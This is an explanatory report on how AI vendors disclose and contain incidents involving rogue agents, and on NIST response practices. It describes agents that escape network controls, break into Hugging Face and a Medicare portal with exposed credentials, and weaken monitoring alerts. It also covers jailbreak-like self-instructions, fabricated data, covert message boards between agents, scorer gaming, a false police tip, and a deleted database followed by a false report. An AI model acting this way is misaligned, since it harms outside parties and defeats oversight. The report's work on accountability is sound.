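OpenAI describes its process more fully in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. The company may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, its staff, users, regulators or the press. It then decides whether the event qualifies as an AI safety incident and how severe it is. A response team contains the problem and investigates its root cause, scope and impact. Afterwards, OpenAI makes longer-term fixes, sometimes holds a retrospective, and reports to the authorities where the law requires it.

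This public summary contains no severity levels, and the only deadlines it mentions are those set by law. It does not commit OpenAI to telling affected customers, although it allows other "external outreach" that OpenAI considers advisable. Customers therefore can't tell from it whether OpenAI would contact them about a particular failure.

### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a separate procedure for tracking, investigating and publicly disclosing its models' misbehaviour. OpenAI defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It had promised the procedure after confirming that its agents were behind an incident on a German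 wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes how the company often waited until it could report several cases together, or added them to the system card for a new model. A system card is a poor place to disclose incidents because its date depends on a product launch and the incident may concern a different model.

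Under OpenAI's new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether the case needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in Axios' *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that an employee who believes OpenAI should disclose an incident, but is overruled, can appeal to senior leadership.

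Everyone in this chain works for OpenAI, and only employees can flag a case, so a customer who notices misbehaviour would have to use one of the company's other reporting channels. Contractors may also face an extra step. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which covers AI safety concerns as well as misconduct, OpenAI asks them to go to their own employer first unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees.

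OpenAI assigns each case to one of three tracks.

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, particularly if it involves third parties | No fixed date |

The incidents that matter most to outsiders are therefore likely to have no deadline. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said it would have put this case on the large investigation track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

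There are good reasons to take longer over such a case. If an agent has broken into another organisation, an early account could reveal an unfixed security hole or get facts wrong about a victim that is still investigating. Legal duties can also delay publication. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before finishing an investigation, which would solve much of this problem, but it has not committed to doing so. It could set a deadline for the notice alone, because a short statement that an incident has occurred need not include anything an attacker could use.

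Each report is supposed to cover what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour. OpenAI says it favours transparency when unsure how significant an incident is, and will publish before it has fully fixed the behaviour. It has since done something like this, disclosing in October that agents working on internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off monitoring alerts, although it had no "satisfying explanation" for their behaviour, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

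OpenAI still decides which cases to report, which track to put them on and when to publish the results of a long investigation. The framework does not require it to publish every unusual output, which no vendor could usefully do. But without a clear threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a month without reports had no incidents. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. It also says it is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government.

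### The first six reports

OpenAI published six reports together with the framework:

- An unreleased model inserted jailbreak-like instructions into the summaries it used to continue its work, including directions to ignore developer messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions into its summaries to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data.
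- A model that was asked for earnings figures for a Californian county used an exposed API key, a credential for accessing a software service, without authorisation. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up.
- Models uploaded files to public hosting services on two occasions without asking the user, in one case to have a web page to cite as a source.
- Models used OpenAI's internal software repository as a message board, exchanging requests and answers between training samples that were supposed to be separate.
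- Agents that had been told to use only local files uploaded a workbook to a public hosting service so that other agents could retrieve it.

Press accounts differ on the period these reports cover. OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in the last six months, and The Korea Times gave the same period. But Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* dates the earliest case to October 2025, about 11 months before publication, and Fried and Sabin also date the first of the two uploads to October.

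The two accounts are compatible if "observed" refers to when OpenAI noticed the behaviour. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates for the first four reports: 9 August for the jailbreak-like instructions, 9 July for GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries, and 25 May for both the API key and the upload made to obtain a citation. All fall within the six months. The upload appears to be the October case, which would mean OpenAI took about seven months to discover it. The Indian Express dates the workbook case to April 2026.

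A case enters the procedure only after someone notices it, so a deadline of six business days does not help during those seven months. How soon the public hears about an incident therefore depends at least as much on OpenAI's monitoring as on its publication targets.

OpenAI said that the six reports did not cover all known cases or the full range of severity in its framework, and warned against using them to estimate how often misalignment occurs. At least four of them involved training, testing or an unreleased model. The reports are useful to other developers who might encounter the same behaviour, but they contain little about how agents fail when customers use them.

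### Other developers and the White House accord

It is unclear whether Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI has published an equivalent to OpenAI's framework, with a defined route from an employee's report to public disclosure and a time limit for each stage. When OpenAI released the framework, it said that the industry had no common framework with explicit standards for disclosing misalignment, but individual companies could still have their own policies. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, but this does not commit them to disclosing future ones.

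The companies have made one joint promise relevant to agent failures, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The accord asks companies to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and has no legal force, and Trump himself called it "morally binding".

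An outside auditor could still be useful. OpenAI's framework depends on the company's own judgement at every step, and an auditor with access to the internal record of flagged cases could check how many OpenAI decided not to publish, and why. The auditor would have much less to check at a company that never wrote down when it would disclose an incident. If a company ignored the auditor's findings, the accord would give neither the government nor a customer a way to enforce them.

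### What is the customer told?

A vendor's promise to notify customers of a security breach may not cover an agent that misbehaves. A breach usually means that someone accessed data or systems without permission. If an agent emails a client an internal price list that it was allowed to open, the vendor could reasonably say that nobody breached its security.

According to Global News, OpenAI said it did not report the wiki activity partly because it did not amount to a security incident. The company then said it would develop criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a breach. Its framework is meant to cover such activity, but through disclosure to the public. A customer would learn from it that a model had misbehaved somewhere, but not necessarily that the same thing had happened in its own account.

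OpenAI has other documents that could lead it to tell someone about a problem. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers vulnerabilities in other organisations' software. *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for customers who build on OpenAI's models through the API, describes a system that checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly.

| OpenAI document | What sets it in motion | Who finds out |
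|---|---|---|
| Misalignment reporting framework | Model behaviour that OpenAI decides to disclose | The public |
| *Frontier Governance Framework* | An incident that OpenAI must report by law | The authorities |
| *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* | A vulnerability in another organisation's software | The software's vendor or maintainer and, in some circumstances, bodies such as CISA |
| *Misalignment monitoring* | An agent action that looks inconsistent with the user's instructions | The API customer, whose conversation OpenAI may stop |

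The monitoring system comes closest to notifying a customer that the customer's own agent has gone wrong. It reviews consequential actions, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes, along with the model's reasoning. Because the review runs separately from the agent's work, the agent may already have sent the data by the time the system stops the conversation. Stopping it can prevent further damage, but someone still has to find out what the agent did before then.

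A flag from this system is also much weaker than an incident notice. OpenAI says a flag means the agent's actions need review, and does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. It warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, so the customer has to investigate each flag and cannot treat the absence of flags as evidence that nothing went wrong.

OpenAI also tells customers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. This is sensible, but it leaves customers much of the work of preventing losses. If a company turned off approval to save time and its agent then deleted a database, the company might find it harder to argue that the vendor should pay.

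The customer's contract will usually determine who bears the loss. The incident-response section of the *Frontier Governance Framework* does not mention compensation, and neither a bug bounty nor a public report repays a customer for lost work. Before giving an agent access to important systems, a customer should check whether the contract's notice clause covers unauthorised actions by the agent or only security breaches. It should also check when the notice period begins, because "within 72 hours" could run from when the vendor first suspects a problem or from the end of an investigation that took months. Any cap on the vendor's liability matters too, because an agent that costs a few hundred dollars a month can destroy records worth far more.

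People without a contract with the vendor have even less to rely on. The owner of the exposed API key in OpenAI's third report may never have been a customer, and the same goes for a software maintainer whom an agent tries to deceive. OpenAI's investigators consider whether an incident affected anyone outside the company, and a large investigation may include notifying those people. But large investigations have no fixed date, so someone whose credentials an agent has used could wait a long time to learn that the credentials need replacing.

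## How fully and how fast have vendors disclosed agent incidents?

When an agent harms someone outside the company running it, the public usually learns about it weeks or months later. In several of the best-documented cases, most of that time passed before the vendor noticed the problem. Vendors then often took more time to tell those affected, and few published accounts identify both the full cause and the exact model involved.

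### Seven incidents compared

The table covers six incidents from training or testing and one failure of a product that a customer was using. The time in brackets is the disclosure delay, from the agent's first known action to the first public report.

| Incident | First action | Vendor detected it | Affected party told | Public disclosure | First to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 8 July 2026 | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July (8 days) | Hugging Face |
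| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 | August | 10 September | Late September (about 14 weeks) | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Spring 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Early September (more than two months) | Reuters |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | April 2026 for the earliest | 21–30 July | Unclear | 30 July (three to four months) | Anthropic |
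| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October (83 days) | Anthropic and the police, on the same day |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | About four months later | Unclear |
| Replit's agent deletes a customer's database | July 2025 | After the customer did | The customer found it | Within days | The customer |

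The Google entry has the least supporting evidence. Parnes, who co-founded the security company Mitiga, writes that Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May.

Only the Hugging Face and Replit incidents became public within a month. In both, the affected party noticed the damage and published first.

### How long vendors took to notice

Late on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming it might have information about a case. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026). Its instructions ruled out logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not ordinary forms (The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false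 tip in unsolved Philly murder*).

Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its AI model had submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, and another nine days to tell them. The police called the delay in "detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026). A rule requiring immediate notice after discovery would have shortened the delay by only nine days.

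The Medicare case was similar. On 18 June an OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics in a portal belonging to Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of it in August and emailed the government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI therefore took between 44 and 74 days to detect the access and another 10 to 40 days to email the government, 84 days in total.

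OpenAI had more opportunities to catch the Hugging Face incident early. Agents taking a cybersecurity test got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then used other people's exposed credentials to break into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August lists several earlier warnings:

- On about 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a company software store as a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
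- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the message board and to the test behind it. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after a second alert, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the software store. They took it offline and made repairs, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

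According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered, although some of their staff had already seen it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response. "Detection" therefore needs a careful definition, because if a reporting deadline starts only when senior managers understand an event, poor internal communication gives a company more time to report.

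OpenAI had not yet connected its agents to the break-in when Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected any OpenAI data. It received a new security alert on 19 July, found evidence on 20 July that its agents were involved, and disclosed their involvement publicly on 21 July.

The length of the delay also depends on which date counts as the start of the incident. The table dates the Hugging Face incident from 8 July, but on 26 May agents had already used other people's Hugging Face credentials to create material on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this activity is connected to the July break-in. If the May activity is counted as a separate incident, it became public 10 to 13 weeks later, when OpenAI first described it in August.

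Anthropic found its three break-ins only by reviewing old cybersecurity tests. It began the review after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, according to the Mondaq legal analysis *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. Among 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, Anthropic found six that had led to unauthorised access. The tests ran in an environment supplied by the evaluation firm Irregular, where a configuration error had left the machines online. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

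Six runs in 141,006 is a very low rate, but those runs harmed three organisations, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the error for months. OpenAI also found the Medicare breach by reviewing old records after the Hugging Face incident. One company's disclosure can therefore lead others to find their own incidents, which is a good reason to publish even when the victims already know.

Victims can't be relied on to notice incidents either. The Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

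### When outsiders told the public first

In four of the seven cases, someone other than the vendor made the incident public first. The German wiki incident is the clearest example of a vendor knowing about an incident and not disclosing it. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message* that OpenAI's agents spent roughly two months exchanging tips on cheating in tests on DseWiki, a largely dormant site about programming. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

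The wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page. The researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or systems linked to OpenAI, and they took this as evidence that OpenAI's staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and OpenAI did not say when it learned of the activity.

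Reuters reported the story in early September, citing OpenAI employees who said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI then confirmed the incident but denied that any company lawyers had pressured employees, which does not fully address the claim about executives. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said OpenAI had refused to answer.

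According to a syndicated report on NDTV, OpenAI has acknowledged other incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. It has since set deadlines for publishing some cases. The deadlines may help with incidents like the one involving the wiki, which staff knew about but the company had not published.

OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public about two weeks later. He raised the case at the United Nations General Assembly, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*.

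Private notices seem to be much more common than public reports. Information Age reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving misaligned agents. Parnes counts roughly 30 incident accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates from lab reports and documented cases that the real number is over 80. One incident can affect many organisations, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but many of the notified organisations have probably never appeared in a public report.

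### How complete are the accounts?

The Hugging Face incident has the fullest public record of any agent failure so far. OpenAI published a 37-page report with a timeline that gives the times of many events to the minute. On the same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. Hugging Face had already released its own technical account on 29 July.

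Even this record has gaps. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. The prompt matters because an instruction to keep trying, or a failure to state what was off limits, could have contributed to the break-in. OpenAI names one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, but identifies the other, which carried out most of the activity, only as an internal research model. It also calls one affected service "Organization 1". The missing name probably matters little to the public, because agents had used only one account there and OpenAI found no wider damage.

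OpenAI and the outside analysts, METR and Redwood, gave different explanations for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that the models tried to find or steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce an answer to any of the tasks, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get the automatic scorer to accept their answers as legitimately obtained. If this is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

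OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood could examine. They looked at events from 7 to 13 July and had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. The review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after that period. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. Nolan reports that David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argued that groups like METR need to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access.

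METR was more positive. It received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw written reasoning, and called this "an excellent precedent". Both assessments are reasonable. The reviewers disagreed with OpenAI's conclusion on an important point, which suggests they had real freedom within their scope. But they could not investigate the earlier warnings, which bear most directly on OpenAI's conduct.

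The Medicare disclosures are harder to assess because less information is public. OpenAI said that the agent did not access personal health records or sensitive data, according to The Straits Times. The AI Incident Database's entry also says that no personal Medicare information was known to have been accessed. But Dinheiro Vivo reports that the agent ran commands, saved files and viewed internal files, statistics and credentials. Security assessments ordinarily treat credentials as sensitive, so a reader who saw only OpenAI's statement could underestimate the breach.

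### Manifold's ledger of 59 incidents

The broadest figures on delay come from Manifold Security, which sells AI security products. As of 30 October 2026, its ledger contained 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator had not intended. For each incident, Manifold measured the time from the first action to disclosure and checked whether the published account gave details such as the root cause, model and version, system prompt and reasoning settings.

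IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time from first action to disclosure | 70 days |
| Incidents with the root cause fully disclosed | 24% (about 14 of 59) |
| Incidents with the exact model and version disclosed | 12% (about 7 of 59) |
| Core details of the agent's setup not fully disclosed | 92% |

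The low figure for model and version matters because a company running an agent on the same model needs to know whether it is exposed to the same fault, and a brand name such as "Claude" or "ChatGPT" covers many versions. The exact version is less immediately useful when the model is unreleased, as in the Medicare case, but a consistent label would still let outsiders see whether the same model was behind several incidents.

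Manifold's percentages count only full disclosure. Bastien Eymery, a vice president at the company, said that most accounts contained "some information", so the share with nothing useful about the cause must be smaller than 76%. IT Brew gives no separate figure for partial disclosure.

Manifold can count only public incidents, so its median excludes those that vendors or customers never disclosed and recent ones that are not yet public. An incident from September 2026 could appear in the October ledger only if someone disclosed it within about two months. If other recent incidents take a year to emerge, they will raise the median later.

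Better detection can also raise the median delay. If a vendor searches its old records and publishes an incident from ten months ago, it adds a delay of about 300 days to the ledger, while a vendor that never searches adds nothing. OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so long delays in future editions may partly reflect a more thorough search. Separate figures for the time to detection and the time from detection to disclosure would be more informative.

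The company also has a commercial reason to emphasise how little vendors disclose, because worried customers may buy more security products. Its median still fits the cases in the table above, most of which took two to four months. But those are among the best-known cases, so they are not an independent check on the other incidents in the ledger.

### Why vendors waited

OpenAI's main explanation for the Medicare delay was that it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the people affected. Kwon told the Australian inquiry on 6 October that this had been a mistake and that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the inquiry, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

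Early disclosure can be useful even if it gets some facts wrong, because the people affected can start protecting themselves before they know the cause. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know which model had powered the attack and was still checking whether the attack had affected customer data. Even so, it told users to replace their access credentials and review recent activity on their accounts.

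Early contact can also speed up the investigation. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left behind, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response and seen OpenAI's internal server name in its evidence. The two companies compared their findings and established the same day that they were probably investigating the same incident.

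Another reason to delay disclosure is to fix a weakness before describing it. OpenAI reported a flaw in the software store to its maker, JFrog, on 6 July, weeks before publishing a technical account. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that the right delay depends partly on how long a company needs to fix its vulnerabilities, but he still thought 70 days was far too long.

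This argument justifies keeping technical details from the public for a time, but not from the organisation whose system has the weakness, because that organisation usually has to fix it. Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, similarly told IT Brew that a vendor may need to contact users of the software before going public. In some cases the victim has nothing to fix. The Philadelphia form worked as designed, so Anthropic could have called the police on 28 September without putting anyone at risk.

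OpenAI denied that the wiki activity was a security incident and argued that it resembled behaviour the company had already reported. Both points have some merit, because anyone can edit the wiki without breaking in, and publishing every repeat of a known behaviour could bury the important cases. But the moderators still had to clean up the pages, whether or not OpenAI had seen similar behaviour elsewhere. Researchers can also learn from a thousand similar events, but not from one, that the first fix did not work or did not reach every system.

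OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report but would not say when, so it is unclear whether OpenAI filed it before or after the Reuters story.

Anthropic did not publicly defend the nine days it took to notify the Philadelphia police, but it said the incidents in its October report "had minimal real-world impact". The website had marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. That was luck, because Anthropic's own safeguards had failed to stop the submission. The police pointed out that unsolved murders involve grieving families and investigators who rely on tips. Anthropic could not have known on its own what happened to the tip, because the police had to look it up in the website's records. A vendor that waits to judge the impact before notifying anyone may be waiting for information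 that only the affected party has.

Part of the Medicare delay came from OpenAI treating the breach as a technical matter. Kwon said staff wrote to a publicly listed address because they wanted to reach their "technical counterparties", KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. He accepted that OpenAI should have contacted ministers. An email to a general inbox can formally satisfy a duty to notify without informing the right people, particularly at a large agency.

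Vendors may also have unstated reasons to delay disclosure, because it can lead to lawsuits and investigations. A non-profit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, in a case that the company calls "completely without merit", and Australia is considering whether the Medicare breach broke its laws. These cases don't prove that legal risk delayed any particular disclosure, but a vendor that decides for itself when to publish has a financial interest in the timing.

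Delayed disclosure can also lead to the loss of evidence, because organisations typically keep audit logs for 90 days, as Parnes notes. If Services Australia, which runs Medicare, kept its logs that long, those from 18 June would have expired six days after OpenAI's email arrived. Logs of the earliest of Anthropic's break-ins, if kept for 90 days, would have expired by the time of the public announcement, unless the victim had been told privately in time to save them.

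OpenAI says it can now disclose incidents much faster. Kwon told the inquiry that the company monitors models in training in real time and notifies affected parties before it fully understands an incident. He said it had alerted the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. If notification this fast becomes normal, it will remove most of the delay seen in the Medicare case, but this is one example, and it comes from the company whose delay the inquiry was examining.

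The UK AI Security Institute disclosed its July tests ten days after the first unsanctioned action, even though the tests involved outside victims and several developers' models. Ten days is a useful benchmark for vendors, although a government body has less to lose commercially than they do.

### Incidents in tests and in products on sale

Most of what vendors have disclosed concerns training and testing, often with safeguards switched off, as in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the break-ins it found.

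These results are encouraging, but the vendors produced them after the event, when they already knew what to look for. The results also concern hacking, while the false police tip is closer to everyday use because it involved an ordinary web form and a model that customers can buy. A filter designed to block cyberattacks would probably not have stopped it.

Vendors can also search records of their own tests more easily than records of what agents did in customers' accounts, which privacy terms may prevent them from reading. The shortage of reports about products on sale is therefore weak evidence that those products rarely fail.

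Disclosure works differently when a customer sees the incident and can report it publicly before the vendor does. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes software from plain-language requests. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, although he had told it not to make changes. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Lemkin posted about it on X, and within days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly apologised and announced changes to separate test and live databases.

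The public heard quickly because Lemkin was watching the agent, kept its messages and had a large audience in the software industry. Most customers have no such audience. A small business that loses a database in the same way may contact the vendor's support team, accept a refund and never publish anything.

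## How should an organisation contain an agent incident and recover from it?

A company whose agent is deleting files has to stop the damage that day, without waiting for the vendor to publish an account of the fault. The steps are mostly the same as for an ordinary cyberattack, but they are harder with agents because agents act through accounts the company gave them, often on several services at once.

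### The ordinary response cycle

NIST's Special Publication 800-61 is the standard US guide to responding to cyberattacks. Nelson (2026) writes in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that the first edition, in 2004, helped organisations build a response team as a new function. Revision 3, from 2025, treats incident response as part of an organisation's whole cybersecurity strategy and follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The right-hand column below gives examples from the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide that adapts the incident response cycle to AI systems.

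| Function | Ordinary work | Examples for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policy and assign roles | Decide who may put a new model into production |
| Identify | List assets and assess risks | Keep inventories of models, prompts and datasets |
| Protect | Harden systems | Limit access to the model and filter its inputs and outputs |
| Detect | Watch for signs of an attack | Monitor the model's behaviour as well as the network |
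| Respond | Contain the attack and remove its causes | Return to a safe earlier version, revoke leaked keys |
| Recover | Restore normal service | Rebuild from a trusted copy and test it before going live |

Organisations govern, identify and protect before an incident, and afterwards they use what they learned to improve that preparation. Suppose a criminal logs in with an employee's stolen password. Monitoring flags a login from an unusual country, and responders disable the account and disconnect the employee's laptop. They remove any malware or extra accounts the criminal left, restore damaged files from a backup and look for ways to prevent a repeat. This works well when the intruder's behaviour looks unusual and most of it happens on machines that the company can disconnect.

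### Where agents strain the cycle

An agent usually works through a valid login, so its harmful actions can look like authorised work. The login may also allow far more than the task requires. The SC Media commentary *Think of identity dark matter as a containment challenge* gives the example of an agent that summarises invoices through an account that can also change payment details. In the Hugging Face break-in, one shared credential gave the intruding agent administrator access across several clusters of machines.

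Few companies automatically block an agent's actions when it exceeds its task. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 people working in IT and security. Only 11% reported automatic blocking, while 38% leave the decision to a human reviewer. Another 24% only record what happened, so they will find out only when someone reads the log.

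Cutting off an account's access is also difficult. When a person or program signs in, the service issues a token, a digital pass that keeps working without the password. Disabling an account and resetting its password therefore does not evict an intruder from Microsoft 365, as Sleuthifer's *Containment in Microsoft 365* explains. Wes (2026) adds in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* that defenders can revoke a token and still leave working access elsewhere. Both were writing about human attackers, but agents use the same kinds of token.

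Companies often leave exposed credentials active for years. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding them, reported that 64% of the valid credentials it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026). As the article's title suggests, one reason is that companies don't know which services will stop working if they revoke a credential.

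Isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach many tools and connected services, participants pointed out at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, ExecutiveGov reports. If the agent runs on its vendor's servers, disconnecting the laptop of the employee who started it may have no effect on the agent. More than 400 people from government, industry and academia discussed how to manage AI incidents at the workshop, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November.

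Participants also warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by an agent. A network record might show that the agent connected to the company's email provider, as it does every day, but not that it had misunderstood its task. They therefore also wanted records of the agent's reasoning and execution.

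Poor visibility can also lead to an overreaction. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that responders who can't establish the scope of an AI incident may suspend far more of a system than they need to. If a hospital turns off every agent because one has misfiled records, the shutdown could cause more disruption than the misfiling.

Agents can also act faster than people can respond. According to NIST's workshop report, response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI (quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). One remedy is to authorise containment before an incident, as CISA urged organisations to do, according to Eddy (2026) in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*. CISA was concerned with attackers' agents, but a company has just as little time to respond when the agent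 is its own.

### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices that build on SP 800-61. The practices are meant for control incidents, in which an agent breaches its operator's limits without anyone telling it to. The agencies wrote them primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, but add that they "may also apply to deployers".

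The agencies promoted the document to different audiences. CISA emphasised unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations using AI to adopt the practices. The document's own wording is closer to CISA's description, and several of its steps require having the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.

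The first two practices concern preparation. Operators should give agents only the access they need, state the limits of the task, and restrict network connections to an approved list where possible. They should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup. The agencies also recommend a written policy that sets out how to respond to each defined scenario, and software that enforces it automatically. Staff should run drills, agree on how to score severity, and give outsiders a way to report problems. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a run starts.

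Limiting agents to a list of approved network connections could have prevented several of the incidents described earlier, in which agents under test could reach the open internet. But a developer can't easily test how an agent uses the live web while blocking most of it, so those tests depend more on monitoring.

Practices 3 and 4 cover detection. Operators should define what each agent may do and monitor the model, the harness, the machine it runs on and the network. They can plant "canaries", decoys that an agent should encounter only if it has left its permitted area. They should prevent agents from accessing the monitors and logs, and test the monitors with simulated attacks. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* highlights the advice to treat a model's output as a possible attack on the monitor reading it. This matters when the monitor is a language model, because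 a sentence in the agent's output could cause it to ignore the rest.

Practices 5 and 6 call for automatic shutdown of the affected runs and a pause for similar agents. A monitor that fails or shows signs of tampering should also trigger the shutdown policy. Operators should revoke any credentials the agent accessed, rebuild compromised environments and remove ways back in, such as hidden code. They should keep the records needed to reconstruct events. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the agent's should cross-check them, since a related model might miss the same things.

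Practice 7 covers recovery. Operators should rebuild from verified copies, fix the weaknesses that the agent used, and confirm that monitoring and shutdown work before restarting. They should also check that the new controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. They should record who accepted the remaining risk.

If the incident happened during training, the recovery should not make later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if a developer penalises the model each time a monitor catches it breaking a rule, the model could learn to evade the monitor instead of following the rule.

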